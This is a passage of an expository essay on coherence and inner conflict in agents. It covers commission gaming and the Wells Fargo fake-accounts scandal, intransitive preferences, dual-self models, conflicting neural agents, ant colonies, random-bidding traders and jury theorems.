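Cheating needs a slightly different model. Suppose a worker can raise the measured result by useful work or by faking, and the firm can't tell them apart. Each costs the worker half the square of the effort. At a commission rate of *c*, the worker puts *c* into each. The firm gains *c* from the useful work and the two efforts together cost *c*², so the surplus is *c* − *c*². The best rate is again a half. A full commission would produce twice as much useful work, but the cost of the faking would cancel the net gain from that work, leaving no surplus.

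In a 2014 study, Ian Larkin measured how much one kind of gaming cost a large company that sold software to businesses. Its salespeople earned a higher commission rate the more they sold in a quarter. Suppose the rate is 5% on the first €1 million and 15% after that. Two €1 million deals in separate quarters earn a salesperson €100,000, but the same two deals in one quarter earn €200,000. The salesperson can therefore gain by offering a customer a discount to sign sooner. Larkin found that salespeople agreed to lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would benefit them, and he estimated that this cost the company 6 to 8% of its revenue.

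A constant commission rate would remove the reason to shift deals, which is one argument Holmström gives for simple contracts. But the rising rate may also have made people work harder or attracted better salespeople, so Larkin's figure doesn't prove that the company should have switched.

### Accounts that customers never asked for

In 1998, the American bank Wells Fargo began to put more emphasis on sales volume, especially on *cross-selling*, which meant selling more products to existing customers. In its 2012 statement of values, the bank promised to start with what customers needed, but managers pressed branch staff to meet sales targets that it has since admitted were unrealistic.

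According to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, the bank also admitted that between 2002 and 2016 employees forged signatures, opened accounts without customers' consent and moved customers' money into them. Some altered customers' contact details, partly to prevent colleagues from reaching them for satisfaction surveys. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, customer care is hard to measure, but these employees were also sabotaging the bank's existing measure of it.

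The CFPB (2016), the federal regulator for consumer finance, reported the bank's own finding that, from May 2011 to July 2015, staff opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts that customers may not have authorised. About 85,000 of these accounts incurred fees, totalling some $2 million. The law firm Goodwin's *CFPB Assesses Largest Fine in Agency's History* (2016) reports that there were also as many as 565,000 such credit cards, and that the bank dismissed roughly 5,300 employees.

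The bank gained very little from the fake accounts, which earned it $2.6 million by an estimate Holmström cites. The first round of penalties, in 2016, came to $185 million, and a 2020 settlement with the Department of Justice and other authorities cost $3 billion. The Federal Reserve also limited the bank's size in 2018, removed the limit in 2025 and closed the case in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

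Hidden action explains why branch staff could fake accounts, but not why the faking went on for so long. The retail division's top managers knew about the practices as early as 2002. One internal investigator called the problem a "growing plague" in 2004, and another wrote a year later that it was "spiraling out of control". Senior managers in the division questioned the sales strategy, but the division's leaders refused to change it. These leaders played down the problem to the board and blamed individual employees.

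The division's leaders were hiding information from the directors they worked for, which was a second agency problem above the first. Shareholders, who were even further removed, relied on the figures for products per household that staff were inflating. According to the SEC, which regulates securities markets, the bank regularly presented these figures to investors as proof that its strategy was working.

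### Do the owners want the same thing?

All this assumes that the owners share a single goal, which managers can serve or neglect. Jensen and Meckling assume that outside shareholders care about a company only because it affects their wealth. If so, owners can agree more easily than a married couple. Suppose a company can pay out €100,000 now or spend it on a project that will earn nothing for ten years but immediately adds €120,000 to the value of the shares. A patient owner favours the project. An impatient owner should favour it too, because they can sell some shares to get money now. Constantine and Patience couldn't satisfy their different preferences separately, because they enjoyed every reward together.

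Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that companies should pursue their shareholders' welfare, which may differ from the highest share price because many shareholders also care about things such as pollution. The economist Milton Friedman had held that companies should make money and leave their owners to spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales replied that this works only if the owners can repair the damage as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. If a company saves €1 million by dumping waste in a river and cleaning it up would cost €5 million, owners who would give up the €1 million for a clean river can't buy one with it. Hart and Zingales concluded that shareholders should vote on such questions.

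This seems right about what owners want, but it brings back the problems of voting. A single yes-or-no vote on the waste can't produce a cycle, but shareholders choosing between three plans for the factory could end up in one, like Ines, Jonas and Kofi with their plot. Some companies avoid this because one person holds most of the votes, which makes that person a dictator in Arrow's sense.

### One goal at a time

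In their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, Richard Cyert and James March doubted that firms resolve these conflicts. They described a firm as a coalition of people who have inconsistent goals and never combine them into one ranking. Each department deals with its own part of a problem and aims for results that are good enough. In prosperous years the firm can pay everyone somewhat more than it takes to keep them, so the conflicts are easier to ignore.

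Cyert and March also thought that firms give *sequential attention to goals*, dealing with one and then another. At Olga's company, the workshop wants long runs of the same chair and the sales team wants to accept rush orders. In January Olga favours the workshop, so costs fall but customers wait. In March, after many complaints, she pays to reorganise production around rush orders. By June costs are too high, and she pays again to switch back to long runs.

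Olga has spent money to return to where she started, as the council committee did with its architect. This could still be a sensible way to run a workshop, just as a driver steers a little left and then a little right to stay in the lane. It would be incoherent if she made opposite choices in the same circumstances, or if she could have seen in January that the complaints were coming and that a mixed schedule would cost less than two reorganisations.

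*A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* has a more pessimistic counterpart in the essay *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations*. It argues that people usually avoid doing two things when they know that one undermines the other, whereas an organisation can easily do both, because departments that disagree have chosen its actions. The essay compares this to Arrow's theorem and suggests that no organisational design can guarantee a high degree of consistency. That is an analogy and not a proof, since Arrow's theorem is about rules for combining rankings. (At least one AI researcher has tried to measure the difference, by having people rank organisations, animals and AI models by coherence.)

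Jensen and Meckling would object to comparing a firm with a person. They write that a firm "is not an individual". They see it as a legal fiction that ties together many contracts, and its behaviour as the outcome of a process like the one that sets the price of wheat. On this view, it is a mistake to ask what a firm's goal should be. List, who counts firms as agents, would disagree. Olga has to pay for both reorganisations whether or not the firm is an agent.

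### Is an agency loss a sign of irrationality?

Jensen and Meckling also deny that agency losses are necessarily wasteful. If an audit costs €4,000 and would prevent a loss of €3,000, it is better not to have one. Anyone who then calls the company inefficient because of Olga's new office is comparing it with a company that could get audits for free. Jensen and Meckling liken this to calling the world inefficient because iron ore is scarce. A single person who maximised expected utility would also accept a loss if preventing it cost more than the loss itself.

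They say that a feasible arrangement would count against their view if it reduced these costs by more than it cost to run. But they add that a critic who found one would still have to explain why it had not already replaced the corporation. Taken too far, this reasoning makes the survival of any practice evidence that it is efficient. A fairer test would be whether the people in charge passed up a change that was clearly worth making, given what they knew at the time and what it would have cost them to find out more.

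Under Holmström's *informativeness principle*, an executive's pay should depend on a piece of information only if it reveals something about what the executive did. When oil prices rise, almost every oil company does well, whether or not its chief executive is any good. Boards could allow for this by comparing each company with its rivals, but as *Kevin Bryan on Bengt Holmstrom* (2016) notes, they often don't. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan argued in 2001 that the reason is poor governance at companies with scattered shareholders, and found that better-governed companies paid their chief executives less for luck. Holmström thinks that removing luck from pay is often right, but that fully removing the effect of oil prices would distort executives' investment decisions. That might justify some pay for luck, but it doesn't obviously explain why companies with more watchful owners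 pay less for it.

The cost of information is a weaker excuse for Wells Fargo. The division's leaders already had the investigators' warnings, and managers had questioned the strategy. A defender could say that the board lacked this information and that supervising the division more closely would have been expensive. That may be true, but the defender would need to show that closer supervision would have cost more than the bank stood to lose.

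The argument that owners have every reason to keep agency costs low also applies only to costs they bear themselves. Olga pays for her office because the buyers of her shares expect the spending and offer less. The bank's customers had no part in setting the sales targets, but they paid fees on accounts they had not asked for, and some saw their credit ratings fall.

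## One person with competing desires

Mr. S. was imaginary, but real people sometimes choose as he did. May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that utility theory cannot describe many people's preferences even approximately, because it requires transitivity. His best-known evidence came from 62 college students who chose between three possible marriage partners, two at a time.

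| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| **Y** | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| **Z** | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

X is better than Y on intelligence and wealth, Y is better than Z on intelligence and looks, and Z is better than X on looks and wealth. A student who always picks the partner who is better on more attributes will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Seventeen of the 62 students chose in this circle, and none chose in the opposite one. The other 45 had transitive preferences.

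The three attributes rank the partners just as Ines, Jonas and Kofi ranked their building plans, so Arrow's theorem applies to a person who decides using only such rankings. A student who always went by looks would avoid the cycle, but looks would then be a dictator in Arrow's sense. Most people have a better solution than a committee does, because they can ask how much extra wealth would make up for plainer looks without having to compare one person's feelings with another's.

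### Tversky's gambles

May's students compared each pair once, so some of the cycles could have been slips. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, lists May's experiment among several that had found no statistically significant violation of transitivity. He set out to produce one by asking people to choose repeatedly between these gambles:

| | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
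| **A** | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| **B** | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| **C** | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| **D** | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| **E** | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Each card gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Neighbouring gambles therefore looked about equally likely to win, and Tversky expected some people to choose the one with the larger prize. The difference in chances between A and E is obvious, so the same people might choose between those two by the chance of winning. Mr. S. followed the same kind of rule when he ignored small differences in pay.

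Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who already seemed to choose this way. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Six of the eight had majority preferences that formed a cycle, and five of these cycles were statistically significant. One student chose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 85%, C over D 80% and D over E 85%, but chose A over E only 15% of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their own preferences had satisfied it.

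He had chosen both the gambles and the students to bring out cycles, so the experiment doesn't show how common cycles are. Later researchers also doubted that he had found any. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne applied a more suitable statistical test to his data and found a significant violation for only one student.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober raised a deeper problem in 2011. Suppose a student's ranking of three gambles depends on her mood. A third of the time it is A, B, C, a third of the time B, C, A, and a third of the time C, A, B. She will then choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. These majority choices form a Condorcet cycle, like the committee's votes, although her preferences are transitive at every moment.

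Regenwetter and his colleagues therefore used a different test. Any transitive ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so if a person's ranking varies but is always transitive, the percentages for the three steps can't add up to more than 200. Tversky's student chose A over D 45% of the time, D over E 85% and E over A 85%, which adds up to 215. But the student made only 20 choices for each pair, so the excess could easily be due to chance. Regenwetter's team re-examined data from Tversky's study and more than 20 others, and found that many of the data sets were consistent with preferences that vary but are always transitive.

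The same count applies to May's 62 students. If all of them had transitive preferences, they would be expected to make at most 124 choices in the direction of the cycle, even with random slips. They made 129, so slips probably don't explain all of the cycles, though the margin is small.

Passing the test doesn't prove that someone is transitive, since a person who chooses in a circle only occasionally can also stay below 200. But the evidence for stable cycles in individuals is much weaker than Tversky's paper suggests. The evidence that people's choices are inconsistent from one occasion to the next is much stronger. Glimcher (2022) argues in *Efficiently irrational* that this inconsistency is a reasonable compromise, because a brain that represented values more precisely would use more energy. Changeable preferences can still cost a person money. If Mr. S. had transitive preferences that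 changed every week, the dean could charge him for a new contract each time.

### Planners, doers and successive selves

Conflicts over time are easier to find. *The modular mind and psychiatry* recounts that Plato, in *Phaedrus*, compared the soul to a chariot with reason as the driver and two horses that pull in different directions. Since the 1970s, economists and psychologists have turned this sort of picture into predictive models.

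In 1981 Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin modelled a person as a *planner*, who cares about their whole life, and a series of *doers*, each of whom cares only about the present. They compared this to the conflict between a firm's owners and its managers. The planner can make overspending less enjoyable, for example through guilt, or can set rules that limit what the doer can spend. The model predicts that people will pay to have fewer options. One example is the Christmas club, a savings account that paid little or no interest but kept the money out of reach until December. The model also predicts that a compulsory pension will increase a person's total saving, whereas someone with no inner conflict could offset it by saving less elsewhere.

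The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks a person is a succession of interests with no planner in charge. Each interest is dominant for a while and has to bargain with those that will follow. These interests conflict because people discount rewards *hyperbolically*, so a reward's value falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. In a simple version, a reward is worth its full value divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives.

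Suppose Nadia can stay up late, which is worth 10 to her tonight, or go to bed and have a clear head, which will be worth 18 to her tomorrow. She discounts each reward by dividing its value by one plus the number of days until she gets it. Tonight she values staying up at 10 and the clear head at 18/2 = 9, so she stays up. Yesterday she valued staying up at 10/2 = 5 and the clear head at 18/3 = 6, so she planned to go to bed.

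But suppose she believes that she will repeat tonight's choice on the next two nights. Staying up is then worth 10 + 5 + 3.3 = 18.3, and going to bed is worth 9 + 6 + 4.5 = 19.5. Ainslie calls a policy like "always in bed by eleven" a *personal rule*. Nadia keeps to it tonight because breaking it would give her reason to expect to break it tomorrow. The theory predicts that one lapse can do far more harm than the lost sleep itself, and that people will look for excuses that don't set a precedent, such as a birthday.

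In 2003 Ainslie and John Monterosso found that rats were more willing to wait for a larger sugar reward when one choice determined a series of three rewards. This supports the arithmetic of Nadia's decision. It is weaker evidence for bargaining between selves, because the rats' later rewards didn't depend on their sticking to a rule.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's *dual-self model*, published in 2006, treats a person as a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves who care only about the present. The long-run self can change what the short-run self wants, but this takes self-control, which reduces the value of an option by half the square of the immediate pleasure forgone. Suppose Nadia's long-run self values fruit at 10, a biscuit at 6 and an ice-cream sundae at 0, and their immediate pleasures are 0, 2 and 4 respectively. If the menu has only fruit and biscuits, fruit is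 worth 10 − 2 = 8 and a biscuit is worth 6, so she has fruit. If the menu also has the sundae, fruit is worth 10 − 8 = 2, a biscuit is worth 6 − 2 = 4 and the sundae is worth 0, so she has the biscuit.

An agent with one fixed ranking would never switch from fruit to a biscuit just because a sundae was also available. Nadia would also pay to eat somewhere that doesn't serve sundaes.

The model can also explain why distraction weakens self-control, if self-control takes more effort when people are keeping something else in mind. Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin had asked people to memorise a number and then choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. About 60% of those with seven digits to remember chose the cake, compared with about 40% of those with two.

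All these models predict that people will reverse their plans, so a reversal can't show which of them is right. Jackson and Yariv also apply their theorem about couples to individuals, and conclude that a person made up of several "personalities" with different discount factors must be time-inconsistent.

### Does the brain have two systems?

In 2004, Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen looked for the conflict in the brain by scanning people as they chose between a smaller gift certificate and a larger one that would arrive later. Several areas linked to reward, including the ventral striatum, were more active when one of the certificates was available that day. Parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delays, and relatively more active when people chose to wait. The Harvard Gazette (2004) reported that two areas of the brain appeared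 to compete for control over behaviour.

In 2007, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher challenged the idea that the brain's reward areas belong to a separate, impatient system. People value immediate rewards more than delayed ones, so a single system that measured value would also be more active when a reward was immediate. Kable and Glimcher offered people a choice between $20 now and larger amounts after delays of up to six months, and used the choices to work out how quickly a reward lost value for each person as the delay grew. If the reward areas belonged to an impatient system, their activity should have fallen faster with delay than the person's valuation did. Instead, it matched the valuation in both patient and impatient people.

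This is a good reason to doubt that the reward areas are an impatient agent inside the brain. It doesn't rule out competing parts, because the activity could reflect the combined contributions of several parts. Similarly, the total score for a building plan doesn't show how many members scored it or whether they agreed.

### How one purpose can produce rival parts

In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analysed decision-making structures mathematically and found that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible system for a single purpose can contain "selfish" agents that conflict with one another. Natural selection therefore wouldn't necessarily remove inner conflict, even though it seems wasteful.

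A made-up fish shows how a limit can have this effect. The fish has one muscle that moves it forwards and another that moves it backwards. If both contract at once, it freezes. The fish may face food, a predator, both or neither, and all four situations are equally common. The table shows how much each response helps or harms the fish's chances of reproducing.

| | Rest | Advance | Retreat | Freeze |
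|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Food** | 0 | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| **Predator** | −10 | −10 | −1 | −5 |
| **Both** | −10 | −10 | −1 | −5 |

A fish with unlimited wiring would advance when there was only food, retreat from every predator and otherwise rest. It would score 0 + 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 over the four situations, an average of 1.

Now suppose the fish has room for only one nerve to each muscle. The forward muscle can respond only to food and the backward muscle only to predators. Each muscle can contract always, never, only when its signal is present or only when it is absent, which makes 16 possible designs. In the best design, food makes the forward muscle contract and a predator makes the backward muscle contract. This fish scores 0 + 6 − 1 − 5 = 0. When food and a predator appear together, its muscles work against each other and it freezes, although retreating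 would be better. The next-best design never advances, so it avoids freezing but never eats, and it scores −2.

The best fish seems to have one part that wants food and another that wants safety, even though both serve the same purpose. An extra nerve that let the predator signal block the forward muscle would end the conflict and raise the average score from 0 to 1. The conflict is therefore part of the best design only if that nerve is impossible or has a drawback that outweighs the 1 point it adds.

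We also can't infer from the forward muscle's behaviour alone that it is "selfish", in the sense of having a goal of its own. A muscle that somehow cared about the whole fish, but could detect only food, would follow the same rule.

In *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems*, Livnat and Pippenger (2008) extended the argument to networks with many components. They found that for almost all behavioural tasks, and for a wide range of limits on the network's complexity, the best possible decision-maker will make systematic mistakes, meaning repeatable errors not caused by missing information.

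A counting argument makes this plausible. Suppose an animal has to turn 20 yes-or-no signals into one yes-or-no decision. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of signals, so the number of possible decision rules is 2 multiplied by itself about a million times, which has over 315,000 digits. The number of ways to wire a network of 1,000 components that each combine two signals has only about 7,200 digits, so such networks can implement only a tiny fraction of the rules. But animals don't face tasks picked at random, and a simple network may be adequate for the tasks that matter to them.

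The 2006 result also shows only what is possible. It doesn't show that Nadia's late nights come from a shortage of neurons, since that would depend on what resources better wiring would require. But it does undermine the inference from inner conflict to a badly designed mind or to opposing evolutionary pressures.

Some genes behave differently depending on whether they came from the mother or the father, and the two sets can have different evolutionary interests. In Edge's *Genomic Imprinting*, the biologist David Haig suggests that this conflict may appear as a disagreement between parts of the brain, because paralysing indecision would make no sense in a mind that maximised a single measure of fitness. But by Livnat and Pippenger's result, such indecision could make sense if the mind had limited means of maximising that measure. Haig may still be right about where some conflicts come from,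 but indecision isn't strong evidence for his view.

Competition between drives may also be a good way to control an animal's behaviour. In *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration*, Guerrero Rosado, Amil and colleagues (2022) simulated an animal whose internal drives competed to control what it did. It moved around an open space much as a rodent does.

### A budget for self-control

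Limits on information can have a similar effect to limits on wiring. *The Evolution of Self-Control in the Brain* (Jimenez-Gomez, 2023) treats a person's genes as a principal with two agents. System 1 is automatic and detects the reproductive gain from breaking a social norm. System 2 is conscious and understands how much keeping that particular norm matters. Norms change too fast for genes to encode, so the genes have to rely on System 2's judgement, but they can't make its goals depend on what System 1 detects.

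If System 2 could always call for maximum restraint, System 1 couldn't learn from its calls which norms mattered most. Jimenez-Gomez solves this by giving System 2 a limited budget of self-control, which it has to use where restraint is most valuable. He compares this to a school that limits how many As each teacher can give, to prevent grade inflation. He proves that as the number of decisions grows, a System 2 with biased goals and a limited budget can get arbitrarily close to the best result for the genes. That isn't the best result for the person, who would like more self-control.

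The model implies that using self-control on one task leaves less for the next. Many experiments seemed to confirm this, but in 2016 a replication by 23 laboratories found almost no effect. The model also assumes that the genes already have a suitable budget to set. It predicts that people will have too little self-control in surroundings more tempting than those in which they evolved. The difficulty of resisting cigarettes and sundaes fits this prediction, but it also fits most other theories of self-control.

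### Do inner agents explain anything?

If Nadia goes to bed because her planner is strong-willed, we still have to explain the planner's strength of will. An inner agent with all the abilities of a person seems to need inner agents of its own, and so on without end.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett answers that the series can stop if each level of agents is simpler than the one above. The parts at the bottom, like the fish's muscles, are so simple that their behaviour needs no psychological explanation. The forum post *dennett on the selfish neuron etc* includes a passage in which he even treats individual neurons as "micro-agents". Dennett's answer avoids the regress, but it is less useful for explaining Thaler and Shefrin's planner, because planning for a whole lifetime is most of what they wanted to explain. Calling each of the brain's tens of billions of neurons an agent also doesn't let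 us predict when Nadia will go to bed.

*Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems* rejects inner agents of any size. On this view, Nadia at noon and Nadia at midnight are "one person or agent with conflicting interests", and her interests can't have utility functions of their own. She responds to different rewards at different times. Fudenberg and Levine's model gives this objection some support, since they show that their two selves behave like a single person who loses some utility by exercising self-control. Ainslie's theory is harder to restate in terms of a single person. In his theory, Nadia keeps her rule tonight because she can't be sure what she will do tomorrow, and she has to treat her later choices as something to predict and influence.

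Appealing to inner selves also risks explaining too much. In 2002 Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler considered a person who has several rankings of the options and follows one of them on each occasion. They proved that with *n* options, *n* − 1 rankings are enough to fit any pattern of choices.

The proof starts with an option, *y*, that the person doesn't choose when everything is available. Each of the other options gets a self who ranks that option first and *y* second. When the person chooses something other than *y*, the choice matches that of the self who ranks it first. When the person chooses *y*, at least one other option must be missing, and the self who ranks that missing option first would also choose *y*.

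With three options, two selves are therefore enough. If a student chooses in May's circle and picks X when all three partners are available, one self could rank them X, Y, Z and another Z, Y, X. The first chooses X over Y and Y over Z, and the second chooses Z over X. The same method would fit a student who chose in the opposite circle, so it gives no reason to expect one circle more than the other. May's majority rule does give a reason, because it specifies in advance how the three attributes will combine.

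A theory of inner selves can therefore be informative if it specifies which self will be in charge and when, as the dual-self model does for people who are trying to remember seven digits. It can also be informative if it needs very few selves. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler proved that as the number of options *n* grows, almost every possible pattern of choices requires the full *n* − 1 rankings. If two selves are enough to fit someone's choices from every possible menu of ten desserts, the theory rules out nearly every other pattern of choices that person could have made.

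## Ant colonies and simple traders: wholes more consistent than their parts

Nadia chose a biscuit over fruit only because the menu also had a sundae, which she didn't order. Real people and animals often make choices like this. Suppose a couple can't decide between two flats, one with a big kitchen and a small garden and the other with a small kitchen and a big garden. They then see a third flat with a big kitchen and no garden. It is no better than the first in any way, so it shouldn't affect their choice. But people who have seen such a flat are more likely to choose the first one. This is the *decoy effect*, and the third flat is the *decoy*.

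### Ants looking for a nest

A whole colony of *Temnothorax* ants can live inside a nutshell. When its nest breaks, the colony has to find another, and it prefers dark cavities with small entrances. Edwards and Pratt (2009), in *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, offered 26 colonies a dark nest with a large entrance and a bright nest with a small one. About half the colonies chose each. Edwards and Pratt then added decoys, such as an even brighter nest with a small entrance. A few colonies moved into the decoy, according to a news report quoted in Animalwise's *The Rational Ant* (2011), but the rest still split evenly between the original two.

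With so few colonies, the experiment could have missed a moderate decoy effect. *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2011) provides better evidence because it compares whole colonies with lone ants given the same choice. The decoy changed which of the two original nests the lone ants preferred but didn't change the colonies' preference, so the colonies were more coherent than their members.

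A colony can manage this because most of its ants never compare nests. A scout that finds a good enough site goes back and leads another ant to it. The second ant inspects the site for herself and may recruit a third. Better sites attract recruits faster, and once a site contains enough ants (a *quorum*), they start carrying the rest of the colony there.

Suppose ten scouts have different standards: the first accepts any nest that scores at least 1, the second any that scores at least 2, and so on up to 10. Seven scouts then accept a nest that scores 7, and five accept a nest that scores 5. Three accept a decoy that scores 3, but adding it doesn't change the other two counts. *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* (Yamamoto and Hasegawa, 2017) shows that units which can only answer yes or no can pick the best option in this way, and reports that workers of another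 ant species have varying thresholds. A lone ant has no other scouts to rely on, so she may visit several nests and compare them herself.

Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014), in *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, kept individual ants from comparing two new nests, one good and one poor. They radio-tagged every worker in six colonies and fitted the nests with automatic doors. Once an ant had entered one nest, the other stayed shut to her until the colony reached a quorum. With this restriction, the colonies took a median of 38 minutes to start moving, the same as without it. When the nests were far apart, all three colonies tested chose the good one, with or without the restriction. When the nests were close together, all three of the other colonies split between them without the restriction, and two of the three split with it. Even without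 the restriction, only 13 of the 115 active scouts entered both nests.

Dividing the work also saves time. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* (Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik, 2018) reports that lone ants took longer to choose between two nests than to accept a single one, whereas colonies were faster when they had two. It also describes an earlier experiment in which lone ants chose much less well among four good nests and four poor ones than between two nests, while colonies chose equally well in both cases.

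But colonies don't always choose better than lone ants. *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues, 2013) found that colonies were better at choosing between similar nests, but lone ants did better when one nest was clearly superior. Recruitment can amplify an early mistake, because ants that find the poor nest first may fill it with recruits before many others have seen the good one.

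### A slime mould that is affected by decoys

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell with no brain. Like an ant colony, it decides by combining the responses of many parts, but it does show the decoy effect. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) let it choose between food with 3% oatmeal in the dark and food with 5% oatmeal under bright light, which harms it. It chose each about equally often, according to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*. When the researchers added a decoy with 1% oatmeal in the dark, about 80% of the moulds chose the 3% food and about 20% chose the 5% food.

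Unlike the ants, the mould usually touches every food before it moves. Each part pulses faster when it touches something attractive, but its rhythm also depends on neighbouring parts, so the parts don't respond to the foods independently.

Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, suggest that the mould and the ants also differ in the strength of their feedback. A tube in the mould that carries more fluid grows thicker and then carries still more, while ants lead recruits to a nest one at a time, which is a weaker form of feedback. In their model, a system with strong feedback can settle on different options depending on how it starts. Reaching a clear decision among more options also takes stronger feedback. Feedback that works well for two options may be too weak for three, leaving 36% of the members at the best option and 32% at each of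 the others. A new option can therefore change the outcome even if no part of the system makes comparisons.

This explains why the mould's choices might change, but not why they shifted towards the dark food. In the model, each food has a single value, so the decoy's closer resemblance to one of the foods has no effect. The contrast with ants is also only approximate, because their feedback strengthens suddenly once they reach a quorum.

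Such changes are not always mistakes. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal that gets food as fast as possible can violate transitivity and let inferior options influence its choices, because the food available now may indicate what will be available soon.

### Traders who bid at random

In a *double auction*, buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. Suppose one buyer values a lamp at €10 and another at €6, and two sellers can supply one lamp each, at a cost of €2 and €8. The total gain is largest, at €8, if the first buyer gets the cheaper lamp and the other lamp isn't sold. If the second buyer gets the cheaper lamp and the first buys the more expensive one, the total gain is €4 + €2 = €6. The market's *efficiency* is then 75%, and this is a Pareto failure if the traders could have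 paid one another to switch.

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that made random offers and learned nothing. When the programs could trade at a loss, average efficiency in five markets ranged from 48.8% to 90%, according to figures reproduced in *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009). When Gode and Sunder stopped them from paying more for a unit than it was worth to them or selling one for less than it cost them, efficiency rose to nearly 100%.

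The auction helps because it accepts the highest bid first. If the two lamp buyers bid at random, one between €0 and €10 and the other between €0 and €6, the buyer who values the lamp more will bid higher 70% of the time.

But the result depends on cancelling all outstanding offers after each trade, a rule that Gode and Sunder described as a simplification. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, simulated 200 traders and found an average efficiency of 91% with this rule and about 50% without it, when each trader makes one random offer and cannot replace it. Cancelling offers only some of the time can work about as well as cancelling them after every trade.

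Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that refusing to trade at a loss is part of the traders' own rationality, not a rule of the market, because no organiser could enforce it without knowing what each buyer thinks a lamp is worth. They also show that the random traders' prices never settle down, with a typical standard deviation of 8.53, compared with 1.70 for human traders. The objection seems right, though avoiding losses is much less than economists usually expect of a rational trader. A well-designed auction can achieve nearly all the possible gains with traders who only avoid losses, but it needs cleverer traders to produce stable prices.

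### Juries and shared mistakes

Condorcet also proved a more encouraging result about voting, now called the *Condorcet jury theorem*. If each member of a jury has the same chance of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, then a majority is more likely to be right than any one juror, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the jury grows. For example, if three jurors are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time.

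The theorem fails if the same evidence misleads everyone. Suppose the evidence is good in 60% of trials, and each juror then has an 80% chance of being right. In the other 40%, a witness lies convincingly and each juror has only a 30% chance. Each juror is still right 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60% of the time.

| Number of jurors | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority right, independent errors** | 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% | 98% |
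| **Majority right, witness sometimes lies** | 60% | 62% | 63% | 62% | 60% |

A very large jury is almost always right when the witness is honest and almost always wrong when the witness lies, so it does no better than a single juror. Five jurors do slightly better than either, because they sometimes see through the lie. Kao and Couzin (2014) reach a similar conclusion about animal groups in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*.

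Replacing some jurors with less reliable ones can make a jury more reliable if the new jurors make different mistakes. *Optimizing Individual and Collective Reliability* (Daoust 2022) gives an example in which 65% of cases are ordinary. Regular jurors are right in 99% of ordinary cases and half of unusual ones, while "erratic" jurors are right in 10% of ordinary cases and 90% of unusual ones. Five regular jurors reach the right verdict about 82.5% of the time. If two erratic jurors replace two of the regular ones, this rises to about 91%, although an erratic juror is right only 38% of the time overall. This happens because the three regular jurors can usually outvote the erratic ones in ordinary cases, and the erratic jurors' votes help the jury reach the right verdict in unusual ones.

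### Do groups of people choose more rationally?

In 2012 the economists Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter reviewed experiments comparing groups with individuals. They concluded that groups' choices are generally closer to what game theory predicts for rational, self-interested players.

In an experiment by Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Without a reward for the right answer, about 58% of individuals got this wrong, compared with 48% of pairs and 26% of groups of three.

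Discussion must have helped, because voting alone can't explain the improvement. If 58% of people are wrong, the majority in a random group of three will be wrong about 62% of the time. But discussion didn't help as much as it could have. If one person who saw the answer had always persuaded the others, only 0.58³, or about 20%, of the groups would have been wrong.

*Decision Rules and Group Rationality* distinguishes groups that outperform their average member from groups that outperform their best member. The study tested 176 groups on problems of this kind, and on average they did not outperform their best member.

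Groups of people also have trouble when each member knows something different, a situation in which ant colonies do well. People tend to discuss what they all already know. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups were eight times less likely to find the best option when the important facts were divided among their members than when every member had all of them.

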